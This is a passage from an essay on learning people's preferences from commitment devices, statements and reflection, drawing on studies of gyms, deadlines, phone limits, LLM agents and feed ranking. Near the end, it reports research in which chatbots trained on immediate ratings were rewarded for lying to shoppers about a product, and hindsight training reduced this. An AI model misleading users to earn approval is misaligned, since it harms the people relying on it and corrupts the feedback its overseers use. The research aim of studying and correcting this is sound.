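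Members might have paid the extra \$7 a visit to make themselves go to the gym. But users predicted 9.5 visits a month and made about 4.2. At 9.5 visits, a monthly fee of \$70 to \$85 is cheaper than the pass, so people who believed their forecasts had a reason to sign up even if they didn't want a commitment device. Members also waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit before cancelling. A sophisticated person might overpay for a commitment device, but she wouldn't overestimate her visits this badly or wait so long to cancel.

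DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that overconfidence about either self-control or efficiency is the simplest explanation for their findings, although pressure from sales staff could account for most of them. They also warn against inferring preferences from contracts alone, since anyone who assumed that gym members had chosen the right contract would have concluded that they attended at least twice a week.

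### Deposits, deadlines and screen limits

Researchers can get cleaner evidence by offering people a commitment device that has no other use. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Those who signed up deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11% signed up. The offer raised the share who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer worked only through those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. So some smokers will risk their own money to act on their wish to quit, though most declined the offer.

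Take-up was far higher when the restriction was a deadline. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch studied 99 professionals on a course at MIT who had to write three short papers. One section got evenly spaced deadlines. The 51 students in the other section set their own, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. They had good reason to choose the last day of the course for all three papers, because the instructor gave no feedback before then and they could still hand in work early. Only 27% chose the last day for all three. The section's average deadlines were 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course. Its grades averaged 85.7, compared with 88.8 in the section with fixed deadlines.

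Ariely and Wertenbroch had randomised whole sections rather than individuals, so they ran a second study in which 60 students proofread three texts for 10 cents per error found, minus \$1 for each day late. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came next, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. The researchers concluded that people know they procrastinate and set themselves deadlines that help, though not as much as they could.

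Only part of this has held up. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and twice the pay. About nine in ten of those who could set binding deadlines did so, and they spaced them out, as in the original. But deadlines of any kind barely affected performance, and many participants never submitted their work, whereas the original paper implies that everyone finished. Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the materials, which the original researchers no longer had, and they note that the average payments in the original don't match its stated payment rule. They also describe an experiment by other researchers in which people earned \$95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those without intermediate deadlines succeeded, compared with about 40% of those with them.

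The report writer's request for a deadline is therefore fair evidence that he would like the report done on time. A machine that gave him a deadline would still have to check whether it helped him, because his request is poor evidence that it will.

The largest of these experiments on phone use found that people wanted limits and that offering them reduced use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults in 2020 to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group couldn't override them immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%,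 over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up \$4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, or 20 cents a day.

The researchers also offered some participants \$2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the next three, which suggests that the habit had weakened. Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments in a model and estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a machine that imposed the average limit on everyone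 would annoy the first group and do too little for the second.

### Contracts to exercise more, and less

A person may also accept a commitment because she misjudges it, or because somebody offered it and she likes to say yes. To check for this, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between a sure \$80 and \$80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. About half (49%) chose the conditional payment, compared with 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

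The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid \$80 only for going 11 times or fewer. Between 27% and 34% of people accepted these contracts, depending on the threshold. Some of them may have wanted to exercise less, but nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less at the same threshold, and accepting one made a person more likely to accept the other. No coherent wish about exercise explains both choices. Confusion between the two contracts doesn't explain them either, since people who expected to make many visits correctly thought they would do well under the contract to go more and badly under the contract to go less.

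Carrera and colleagues show that when people can only accept or reject a commitment contract, even a few errors can make acceptance a poor guide to who wants one. If 5% of people want the contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time, 14% will accept it, and fewer than a third of those who accept will want it.

The researchers prefer a measure in which errors can cancel out. Suppose a woman expects to visit the gym 13 times if she earns an extra \$1 per visit. If she sees no problem with her own behaviour, the offer is worth about \$13 to her. If she would pay \$18 for it, she values the push at \$5. The gym members showed this pattern, even when the researchers excluded the first dollar of incentive, where a general liking for incentives could inflate the answers. They valued each additional visit by their future selves at \$1.78, so they wanted to go more than they expected to.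 But people who placed a high value on the push were hardly more likely to accept the commitment contracts. Some members were also shown their past attendance and told that people at the gym tended to overestimate theirs. This made them value the push more but lowered acceptance of the contracts to go more by 8 percentage points.

Allcott and colleagues give reasons to think that their own results are more reliable. Their participants set limits repeatedly over twelve weeks instead of answering one unfamiliar question. The participants' valuations of the \$2.50 bonus, a measure much like the one Carrera and colleagues prefer, implied even larger self-control problems. People who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of wanting to cut down. These are good reasons, and the repeated use is especially hard to explain as a misreading. Some doubt remains because the surveys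 guided people to set limits that matched their stated ideals, and the researchers expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

### Commitments that fail

People can also want a commitment, understand roughly why they need it, and choose one that hurts them. The report writer's work takes effort worth 6 on the day he does it and brings a benefit worth 10 the day after. With $k = 1$, he values doing the work that day at $-1$, so a same-day penalty for not writing works only if it is above 1. Suppose he is partly naive and thinks that tomorrow his $k$ will be 0.8. He then expects to value the work at $-6 + 10/1.8 \approx -0.44$ and signs up for a penalty of 0.5, which he thinks is enough. The next day he doesn't write and pays the 0.5. If he were fully naive, he would have lost nothing, because he would have seen no need for a penalty.

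Something like this may have happened in *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment that offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments. Customers chose their own savings plan and penalty for defaulting. Bank savings rose a lot on average, but 55% of customers defaulted and lost money. The paper suggests they defaulted because they had set their penalties too low.

The gym contracts failed in a similar way. Of the people who wanted the 12-visit contract and got it, 35% missed the target, so giving up the sure \$80 cost the whole group an average of \$28 each. The contract raised their attendance by 3.5 visits. Carrera and colleagues estimate that impatience makes people undervalue a visit by \$4.39, so the extra visits were worth at most about \$15 to them. In the full model, which also counts the cost of cramming visits into the last days, the average loss is \$18.69.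 The contract raised attendance slightly more among people who had turned it down (by 4.0 visits), which suggests that wanting the contract was a poor predictor of who would respond to it.

### What acceptance and refusal tell a learner

A learner should treat a person's acceptance of a commitment device as evidence that she wants to act differently from how she expects to act, and should give it more weight when she is less likely to have accepted by mistake. To test for mistakes, the learner can offer the opposite restriction and discount the evidence from anyone who accepts both, vary the price, or see whether she renews the restriction after living with it. If a smoker pays every month to have her cigarettes locked up and refuses a contract to smoke more, that is strong evidence that she doesn't simply like smoking. It doesn't show that this particular lock is good for her, or that she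 would want it in every situation, such as on the day of a funeral.

Refusing a contract is weaker evidence. The contented smoker refuses, but so does the naive one who is sure she will stop on her own, and a sophisticated one may refuse because she expects to fail and lose her deposit. Carrera and colleagues calculate that, under one simple pattern of costs, nobody who believes her present-bias factor $\beta$ is 0.8 or higher should want a gym contract if going would be a bad idea on at least one day in five. The average member in their study believed hers was 0.84, but they estimate it was 0.55. By that calculation, she would refuse a contract despite her severe bias.

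Whether people use a commitment device also depends on how it is offered. Most phones and platforms have built-in time limits that few people use, partly because the settings are hard to find, but Allcott and colleagues report that 89% of participants set limits when a survey guided them through it. A learner that treated the unused setting as proof that people were content with their usage would have been wrong about many of them. Allcott and colleagues also suggest that adolescents may not ask for limits because they haven't yet formed long-run preferences about social media. In that case, the fact that they don't ask is weak evidence about what they will later endorse.

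A restriction also produces new data when the person tries to get out of it. In the phone experiment, the researchers randomly varied what happened when someone reached a limit. Some people could extend it at once, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. If a craving fades quickly, a person who still wants the app after twenty minutes probably has a reason to use it. Similarly, when the smoker asks for her hidden cigarettes back, the helper could agree to return them in twenty minutes if she still wants them. He would learn whether her request outlasts the craving, but he would be assuming that her later answer is the one to trust.

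## Learning from what people say they want

The helper who asks the smoker after twenty minutes whether she still wants her cigarettes has to decide how far to trust her answer. A learner that works from language has the same problem with every survey answer, rating and instruction it receives.

### From an answer to a preference

Ratings are the simplest statements to learn from. When a person says she prefers one video to another, the learner can apply the Boltzmann formula to her answer as it would to a choice, and raise its estimate of the first video's utility relative to the second's. But it is hard to get enough answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and reports that answers are extremely sparse. *What News Recommendation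 Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommender whose designers had cut their weekly surveys to one question per topic and still got very few replies. A platform that wants a rating for every item therefore has to predict most of them from other data, such as clicks, which makes its "stated preferences" partly revealed preferences.

A written instruction conveys more, since one sentence can rule out thousands of options, and a language model can act on it without anyone writing down a utility function. But people leave things out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, because she never said she would mind. In a conversation, the agent could ask her about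 layovers before buying the ticket, but it would still have to guess which of the many things she hadn't mentioned were worth asking about.

A statement is good evidence of what a person wants only if she knows what she wants, can say it in a way the learner understands, and has a motive to be candid. The listener who says she wants to love classical music may not know whether she would enjoy it. The traveller knows that she hates long layovers but doesn't say so. The smoker may tell her doctor that she wants to quit because she expects a lecture if she doesn't.

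When the smoker says "I want to quit", the learner should multiply its odds that she does by

$$\frac{P(\text{says it} \mid \text{wants to quit})}{P(\text{says it} \mid \text{doesn't want to quit})}$$

Failures of knowledge, expression or candour usually push this ratio towards 1, where the statement carries no information.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang tested how well people can describe their preferences when they have good reason to try. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed the results of 267, after excluding 23 who pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A".

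Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. Five were hard, with similar average payments or many possible outcomes, and six tested for known departures from expected utility theory. The subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for her. She had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at her 13 choices as she did. Finally, she chose from 13 new, similar pairs.

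The researchers set up two agents for each subject, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One was given her first 13 choices and the other only her prompt, and each predicted her later choices. Her bonus came from a single lottery, picked either by her or by one of the agents, so a bad prompt could cost her money. She didn't know that the researchers would use her later choices to score the agents, so she had no reason to make those choices fit what she had written.

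| What the agent knew about the subject | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| The prompt she wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is small but statistically significant (p < 0.001). Choices added nine points over the agent that knew nothing, and prompts added six. Choices did better in every category: 99% against 95% on easy pairs, 69% against 66% on hard ones, and 70% against 66% on those that tested expected utility theory. Two choices from the hard pairs or the expected-utility tests were enough to equal a prompt, but two easy choices weren't, presumably because most people make the same easy choices.

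A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the later ones, so Claude used the data about as well as economists' usual method. Ellis and Huang got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

They conclude that prompts do worse mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their best evidence is that prompts written by Claude reached 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

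This shows that a text can carry as much information as the choices, but not that the subjects had that information in mind and failed to express it. Claude wrote its prompts from the choices, so they summarised the data they matched. Some subjects may not have known how they traded risk against reward, and others may have stopped after two sentences because they were bored. Follow-up questions would help people who were bored or stuck for words, but wouldn't do much for people who didn't know. The other evidence is weaker. The gap between the two agents was smaller for subjects whose prompts resembled Claude's, but the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation. When GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, they did no better than people's own.

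Choices predicted better than the prompt for 46% of subjects, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. Their advantage was greatest for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which shouldn't change the person's preference under the theory. Subjects could show up to four such patterns, and those who showed none were about equally predictable from prompts and from choices. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of prompts by 4.1 percentage points and of choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more to explain, since they would have to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how they value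 money.

Asking people which source to trust doesn't settle the matter. The subjects had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which isn't significantly more than half (p = 0.133). With about 195 people in that comparison, the true figure could easily be 60%, so people may have some insight into which agent predicts them better, but not much, even in a task where they had just made the choices and written the prompt themselves.

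An agent that has both sources must also decide what to do when they conflict. In the quarter or so of cases where the two agents disagreed, a Claude agent with both the choices and the prompt sided with the prompt 67% of the time, and a GPT-5.4 agent did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this to the companies' training methods, which is plausible but untested. Whatever the cause, the choice of model partly determines whether an agent given both kinds of data follows what a person says or what she does.

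The scoring also favours learning from choices. An agent that has seen 13 choices must predict 13 more of the same kind, and if the subject makes the same mistake in both rounds, the agent gets credit for copying it. This is probably a minor worry for lotteries, because a 20% chance of a prize is unlikely to provoke a craving. But someone who regards departures from expected utility theory as errors would want an agent to correct them, and that agent would score worse.

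An agent that had watched the smoker for 13 days would predict her smoking over the next 13 almost perfectly, while one that had read "I want to quit" would get nearly every day wrong. Ellis and Huang leave present bias and social desirability to future work, and acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases. Their result is good evidence that choices describe people's attitudes to risk better than short prompts do, but it has no bearing on whether a machine should follow choices that the person wishes she didn't make.

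### Ranking a feed by what its readers say

Several studies of social media instead score a ranking by what users say about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ordered tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of them. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, since following an account is a fairly deliberate choice. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

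| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
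| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. In the audit, people's answers also slightly favour this ranking for tweets in general, but go against it for political tweets. Engagement and stated preference therefore conflict for political tweets, though the difference in stated preference is modest.

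Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. By construction, this feed can't do worse than the others on stated preference. It also contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers happier.

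But the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. It also removed hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards the other side about the same. A person who got the feed she asked for would therefore see more that agreed with her. People asked for this with time to think, although Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model might suggest that this sort of bias belongs to the impulsive self and that asking people would remove it. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group, and suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate.

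The size of the side effect is uncertain. The simulation used only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, and readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side, but the researchers chose that rule themselves rather than deriving it from readers' answers.

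A much smaller study, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia's *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), found no such loss of opposing views. Its 20 participants, all aged 19 to 24, first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them any more than with unreliable ones.

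The study's design partly created this gap. Kim and colleagues kept only participants who had engaged with low-quality news and then allotted that category one coin or none. They also told participants to follow their instinct in one task and use their judgement in the other. They disclose the selection, which they made to learn how people make sense of the gap.

In interviews, participants then arranged posts into a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds resembled a ranking by likes and shares less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did. Most participants said they found these feeds more satisfying, but they had made the feeds themselves, and for someone else. People may well want others to see balanced news but want less balance in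 their own feeds, which would reconcile this result with Milli and colleagues' larger one. The 15 available posts were also deliberately mixed.

Four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did it on purpose, because they imagined themselves running a company that needs to keep people on its site. The other two said they wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so a learner trained on their rankings would have got their wishes wrong.

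A person could instead name the values she cares about and leave the recognising to a machine. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, achievement and tradition. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks post $i$ by

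$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{19} w_j\, v_{ij}$$

where $w_j$ is her weight for value $j$ and $v_{ij}$ is how strongly the post expresses it. If she gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for achievement gets $6 - 1 = 5$.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and saw pairs of feeds made from their own Twitter timelines. One feed in each pair followed a value that ranked highly in their answers, and the other used Twitter's own ranking. They correctly identified the feed with more of that value 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and recognised their own feed 63.4% of the time. Accuracy was 72.6% for people who moved one slider and 61.5% for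 those who moved more.

These results concern whether the system did what people told it to. In more than a third of the trials in the second experiment, people couldn't tell that it had. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone liked the new feed better. They found almost no correlation (0.06) between the order of posts in the two feeds, and inferred that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes too far, since a randomly shuffled feed would also show no correlation.

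Their most useful finding for a learner may be that two kinds of statement from the same people agreed only partly. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the weights they chose correlated with their questionnaire answers at only 0.39 on average. Some of the mismatch is noise, but someone can also care about tradition without wanting to read about it. The researchers warn that letting people weight values could trap them among posts that confirm their views, though they didn't measure this. They suggest limiting how far any user can raise or lower a value relative to what others see.

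Designers can also choose a ranking on other grounds and use surveys only to check it. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment in which one feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Researchers surveyed participants every week and found that this feed reduced their exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment.

### The standard picks the winner

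Ellis and Huang find that learning from people's choices works better than learning from what they say they want, while studies of feed rankings mostly find the opposite. The results are compatible because the researchers used different standards of success.

Suppose the smoker says on each of 13 evenings that she doesn't want to smoke the next morning, but smokes on 12 of those mornings. A machine that has learned from her past choices predicts that she will smoke every time, while one that has learned from her past statements predicts that she will abstain.

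| | Scored by what she does | Scored by what she says |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that learned from choices | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Machine that learned from statements | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Data from more mornings would make both columns more precise but would not resolve the disagreement between them. Somebody has to choose which column to use, and that choice is a normative assumption.

A researcher can avoid choosing between the sources by measuring only how well they agree. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, did this with six months of records from a news app. For 77% of 698 users, their stated interests included the category they clicked most. When Park shuffled the lists of interests among users, the figure fell only to 62%. Agreement was weaker for the three categories each user clicked most. The number of categories in both this top three and the user's stated interests,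 divided by the number in either, averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists. So the statements contained real information about behaviour, but not much beyond people's main interest.

Park argues that stated interests, the app's recommendations and people's clicks are all informative, and that none can replace the others. About two thirds of the clicks came from the headline sections, where a story's prominence may matter as much as the reader's taste, so clicks are hardly a neutral measure. A designer can use this kind of audit to find out that the sources disagree, but not to decide which to believe.

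### What the smoker's "I'll quit" is worth

When the smoker says she will quit, she is expressing both a wish and a forecast. The forecast may well be wrong, as it was for most of the high-school smokers in Gruber and Köszegi's data who expected to have stopped within five years. A learner that takes her later cigarettes as proof that she lied has confused the two, because she can sincerely want to stop and be bad at predicting whether she will.

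She may also say it because people expect her to. Imagine that nine in ten smokers who want to quit tell their doctor so, and that six in ten who don't want to quit say they do, to avoid a lecture. Her statement then multiplies the learner's odds that she wants to quit by only 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. If eight in ten of the first group and one in ten of the second gave the same answer in an anonymous survey, that answer would multiply the odds by 8 and raise an even chance to 89%. An answer that goes against the pressure is stronger evidence than one that goes along with it. If she tells the doctor she is happy smoking, the chance that she wants to quit falls from 50% to 20%.

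Asking her again in the same surgery doesn't help much, because politeness gives her the same reason to say the same thing. A learner that treated ten such answers as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and become far too confident, at about 58 to 1.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by never labelling posts as divisive and by having people arrange feeds for somebody else. A researcher could similarly ask the smoker what a woman like her should do about her cigarettes. She might answer more frankly, but she would be giving advice, and people often give advice they don't want to follow.

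Her answer also depends on the question. If a machine adapted the video recommender's survey and asked "Are you satisfied with this cigarette?", she could truthfully say yes twenty times a day, and a learner trained on those answers would keep giving her cigarettes. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* separates questions about immediate satisfaction from questions about long-term interests and about values, and chooses the first kind because it predicts satisfaction with the current video, which may be reasonable for a video. If the machine asked her to divide ten coins among the things she wanted in an ideal week, cigarettes might get none. If it gave her a questionnaire about her values, she might put health near the top and pleasure close behind, which wouldn't show whether she wanted the machine to give her cigarettes. All of these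 answers are stated preferences, so a designer who trusts her words still has to choose which question to ask.

The form of a question can also hide what someone wants. A woman who would like to smoke only at weddings can't say so when asked, "Do you want to quit, yes or no?" She could explain this in a conversation, but the machine could then steer her, which is the danger Armstrong saw in leading questions.

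Finally, saying "I'll quit" has no consequences for the smoker, so she can say it to please the listener or to feel better about tonight's packet. The subjects in the lottery experiment, by contrast, wrote their prompts knowing that an agent might use them to choose their bonus, so careless writing could lose them money. A helper could give the smoker's statement a consequence by telling her that he will act on what she says.

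This works for lotteries because the subject wants the agent to know her preferences, but the smoker may not want the helper to know hers. If she believes he will throw out her cigarettes as soon as she admits she wants to stop, and she is afraid of the first week without them, she has a reason to tell him she is happy smoking.

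## Learning from what people endorse after reflection

A smoker who hides her wish to quit because she dreads the first week might answer differently after thinking about the fiftieth week. To learn her reflective preference, a system can ask her again after she has had more time, information or experience, lead her through a conversation that helps her work out what she wants, or predict, without asking her, what an improved version of her would endorse.

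| Procedure | What the designer fixes in advance | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | What she learns or goes through first, how long she waits, who asks | A second answer, from a person who may have changed a little |
| Guided dialogue | Who leads it, which examples and suggestions she sees, when it stops | An account of what she wants, partly put together during the conversation |
| Idealisation | What the improved person would know, how well she would think, whom she would talk to | A forecast of what someone who doesn't exist would endorse |

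### Showing people their own contradictions

Asking again should work best when a person has broken a rule she accepts. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, set up this situation with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first offered each subject six standard rules of rational choice. One, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that if you pick A from A, B and C, you still pick A when C is unavailable. Another, transitivity, requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.

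For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it applied to a later choice or to make that choice themselves, with real money at stake. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which nobody should want. Subjects accepted the rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

Subjects then chose among lotteries that earlier research had found likely to produce violations. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, and those who had declined it broke it in 24%, which isn't a significant difference. In the last stage, the researchers showed each subject every conflict between her rules and her choices. She could change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. In 47% of cases subjects changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they did neither.

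Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that the subjects themselves came to see as mistakes. But making choices consistent doesn't settle which of them was wrong. Suppose a subject prefers a 20% chance of \$10 to a 40% chance of \$6 when a 20% chance of \$7 is also available, but switches to the \$6 lottery when the \$7 one is removed. Revising either choice would satisfy the rule, but the two revisions leave her with opposite preferences. Or suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing the first preference makes B her favourite, reversing the second makes it C, and reversing the third makes it A. If she tends to revise whichever choice she looks at first, the order on the screen determines which option we take to be her favourite.

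Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data rule by rule. If people revise because they find a rule convincing, they should revise more often to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. This held clearly for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. It failed for *independence*, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which of the two you prefer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of that rule, subjects revised 31% of violations whether they had accepted the rule or its opposite.

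Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who accepted the rule and then broke it revised 21% of their violations on average, while those who accepted and broke its opposite revised 7%. In the original laboratory data, the figures were about 71% and 17%. The effect therefore held for this rule, but participants in the new experiment left most violations unchanged. Some may not have been paying much attention, since 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both.

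When someone keeps breaking a rule she has accepted, a learner needs to know why. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject the independence axiom once they see what it requires, and cite experiments in which subjects kept violating it even after reading arguments for it. They also suggest that people may not understand that they have broken it, because it involves compound lotteries. The learner should respect the choices of people who reject the rule and explain it better to those who don't understand it, but at some point explanation becomes persuasion. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both of the main ways of testing for such mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching".

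In the original study's online experiment, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive, but it makes me more doubtful that revision always reflects insight. We would expect the same pattern if some subjects were going along with what looked like the recommended choice on the screen.

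Other studies had more favourable results. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them where their choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. On average, their reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms tested. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) gave people time to revise choices affected by a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar but better one look attractive. (The \$7 lottery is a decoy for the \$10 one.) People often chose the option favoured by the decoy at first, then changed their minds. With enough time and incentive, the decoy's effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large only when the two main options were equally valuable, so time helped people find the better option when there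 was one.

The smoker's regret is harder to use than a revised lottery choice. When a subject revises a lottery choice, the experimenter can pay out the new one, but a smoker who at breakfast regrets last night's cigarette hasn't yet faced tonight's craving. Her judgement at breakfast isn't neutral either, for the reason Bernheim and Rangel gave about calm choices.

### Waiting for the outcome

A person can reconsider after living with the result of a decision, as well as after thinking about it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use this idea to train chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a conversation when it ends. If the conversation was about what to buy, the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Liang and colleagues contrast two ways to value the conversation:

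$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $\mathrm{EU}$ is the utility she can expect from what she does next. Foresight uses her own beliefs $b$ about the world, while hindsight uses a separate model of the world, $P^W$, which the conversation doesn't affect.

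Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 1 to her, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The only television in the shop lacks it. If the chatbot admits this, she buys nothing, and the conversation has a value of 0 in both foresight and hindsight. If the chatbot lies and makes her 90% sure that the television has 8K, she buys it, and the conversation has a value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in foresight but −1 in hindsight, so training on foresight rewards the lie.

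Liang and colleagues used a language model instead of waiting for real purchases. The model played the shopper, simulated the outcome of her decision and then rated the conversation. They tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, who received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return the item.

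| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward a chatbot for misleading people, and that later ratings can correct the problem. But the correction was easy in one respect, because the researchers gave each shopper a requirement that stayed the same throughout, so the shoppers only had to learn a fact about the television.

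The designer also has to decide how long after a cigarette to ask a smoker for her rating. She may be satisfied after five minutes but ill thirty years later. The machine can't wait thirty years for a rating, so it would have to simulate both her illness and what she would say about it. That simulation could be wrong about her, although Liang and colleagues point out that an error in the world model gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the error doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the user.

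### Users who approve, regret, or never find out

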